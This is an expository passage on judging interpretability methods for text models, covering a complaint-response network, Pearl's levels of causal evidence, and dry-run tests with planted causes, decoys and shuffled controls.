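The network's accuracy of 76% is hardly better than always predicting a timely response. Of the 6,848 complaints, 5,136 received one, so that prediction would be right 75% of the time if the test set has the same mix. The network's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that the network identified about a quarter of the late responses and that a little over half of its predictions of a late response were correct. When Ayers and colleagues retrained the network on resampled data, F1 varied from 0.12 to 0.44.

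Accuracy can be low even when there is a large effect to find. Suppose half of the complaints give dates, and companies are late with 15% of those and 35% of the rest. "Timely" would still be the best guess for every complaint, and even a perfect model of the process would be right only 75% of the time. When accuracy is near the guessing rate, the network's predictions can't be used as evidence for its features.

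The features' estimated effects are correspondingly uncertain. Ayers and colleagues list eight filters with large output weights, and for five of them the interval around the estimated effect includes zero. One of the five, labeled "use of contractions", has an estimated effect of −0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.02. Another, "credit disputes", has one of the two largest positive weights in the network but an estimated effect of only 0.01.

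All three methods that Ayers and colleagues compared associate debt collection with late responses. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the methods learned from the same complaints and none adjusts for the company or the product. Only the network found grammatical features, and Ayers and colleagues count this in its favour. But these features could also be mistakes by the network. Its success on the Weibo posts can't settle the question, because the blacklist there contains only fixed strings and no rules of grammar. Ayers and colleagues also think the conditions for interpreting the estimates as causal effects are unlikely to hold for the complaints data.

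### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose matching each claim to the evidence it needs. They write about the internal workings of language models, but their three levels, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, fit the message filter equally well:

- Association: blocked messages contain "vigil" more often than others. A collection of past messages can show this.
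- Intervention: adding "vigil" to messages raises the share that the filter blocks. This requires changing messages and observing the results.
- Counterfactual: this particular message would have passed without "vigil". This requires knowing what would have happened to the same message under a change that nobody made.

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. The complaint data support only associations, and an experiment would also show the average effect of a change. Counterfactual claims about a fixed filter are easy to check by removing the word and running the filter on the message again, but this is much harder with an employee who has already read the complaint.

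Reaching the right level isn't enough if the evidence fits several explanations, as it would if "candlelight" and "vigil" always occurred together. Joshi and colleagues call these indistinguishable explanations an equivalence class and ask researchers to report the whole class instead of choosing one member.

Joshi and colleagues also discuss an objection from Nanda and colleagues, who would judge methods by their results on well-chosen practice tasks, whether or not the methods recover true causes. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would solve the practice task but fail on the real one. Finding a planted cue such as "#1" doesn't rule out such explanations, because a method that highlights any unusual token would find it every time. The reply is logically convincing but gives limited practical help. Causal theory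 offers conditions under which an effect carries over to new data, but Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can use these conditions to predict where a change to a language model will generalise.

Researchers used a language model to classify 185 claims from 50 papers and estimate how often claims exceed the evidence. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. The figure drops to 47% if stock phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. Both figures describe how readers could understand the wording, not how many findings are false.

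No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared. Lin and Liu (2026) make a similar argument in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, but ask for less. They say researchers who make a causal claim should list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain what would change if it were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section for this. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders worked from abstracts and basic details, which would rarely show whether such a section existed.

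### A dry run on the real texts

The most informative dry run would change as little as possible. For the complaints, a researcher could keep the texts, the network and its settings, and replace only the outcomes with ones that follow a known rule. The length of the texts, the model and most of the competing features then match the real analysis, and the researcher has to guess only the form and strength of the cause. Each part of the test guards against a different error:

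1. *Several types of cause* guard against mistaking skill at one type for general skill. One rule could depend on an exact phrase, one on an idea in any wording, one on two terms together and one on either of two phrases. The last is important because, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out, tests based on counterfactual changes can miss causes that are each sufficient. Every rule needs a weak version, such as the one in which late responses rise from 15% to 35%.
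2. *Decoys* guard against false alarms. Some should be as rare and conspicuous as the cause but have no effect, to expose methods that highlight anything unusual. Others should often accompany the cause, to expose methods that report "candlelight" instead of "vigil".
3. *A dataset with no cause* guards against findings made of noise. The researcher can produce one by shuffling the outcomes among the texts. If no relationship exists, the strongest feature in the unshuffled data has only a 1 in 20 chance of beating the strongest feature in each of 19 shuffled copies.
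4. *Hidden answers* guard against generous matching. Whoever names the features should not know the rules or which datasets are shuffled. This would also show whether people name the rule correctly.
5. *Retraining* guards against a lucky run. The researcher should report how often the cause reappears across training runs and resampled texts, not just whether the best run found it.
6. *A simple baseline* guards against crediting a complicated method for an easy task. Regression on sequences of one to three words would be a good choice, with the same people naming its features.

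*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates why tests need a control with nothing to find. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the researchers deliberately ran many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. The paper repeats the exercise with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT network with random weights. Some of the network's activations still correlated "significantly" with the reviewers' opinions, and a simple classifier predicted the opinions from the activations better than chance.

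Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations, but the classifier's success may be real, because even a random network preserves some information about its input words. Comparing against a random network can therefore show whether a finding depends on what the model learned. Shuffling the outcomes tests whether the finding depends on any link between the texts and the outcome, but neither control detects confounding.

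Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, include several of these safeguards in a five-level scheme for grading methods. They cite a heart disease study in which biologists reviewed gene interactions without knowing which ones a method had suggested and which were controls that the researchers had chosen at random or from the middle of the ranking. Tests with known answers belong to the fourth level, along with trials on at least dozens of varied tasks. The highest level requires new experiments that confirm what the method found.

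Such experiments can provide evidence about kinds of cause that nobody thought to plant. In the heart study, laboratory work confirmed four of the five suggested genes and interactions. Sanchez and Yu also describe a method for text called generative causal testing. It uses a model of brain activity to find phrases that should activate a particular brain region, and a language model summarises what the phrases have in common. The language model then writes new stories around that idea, and researchers scan people's brains as they take in the stories to see whether the region responds. The scans confirmed some of the predictions, but a smaller share overall than the laboratory work on genes did. Yu helped develop both methods, so the high grades the methods receive are not independent.
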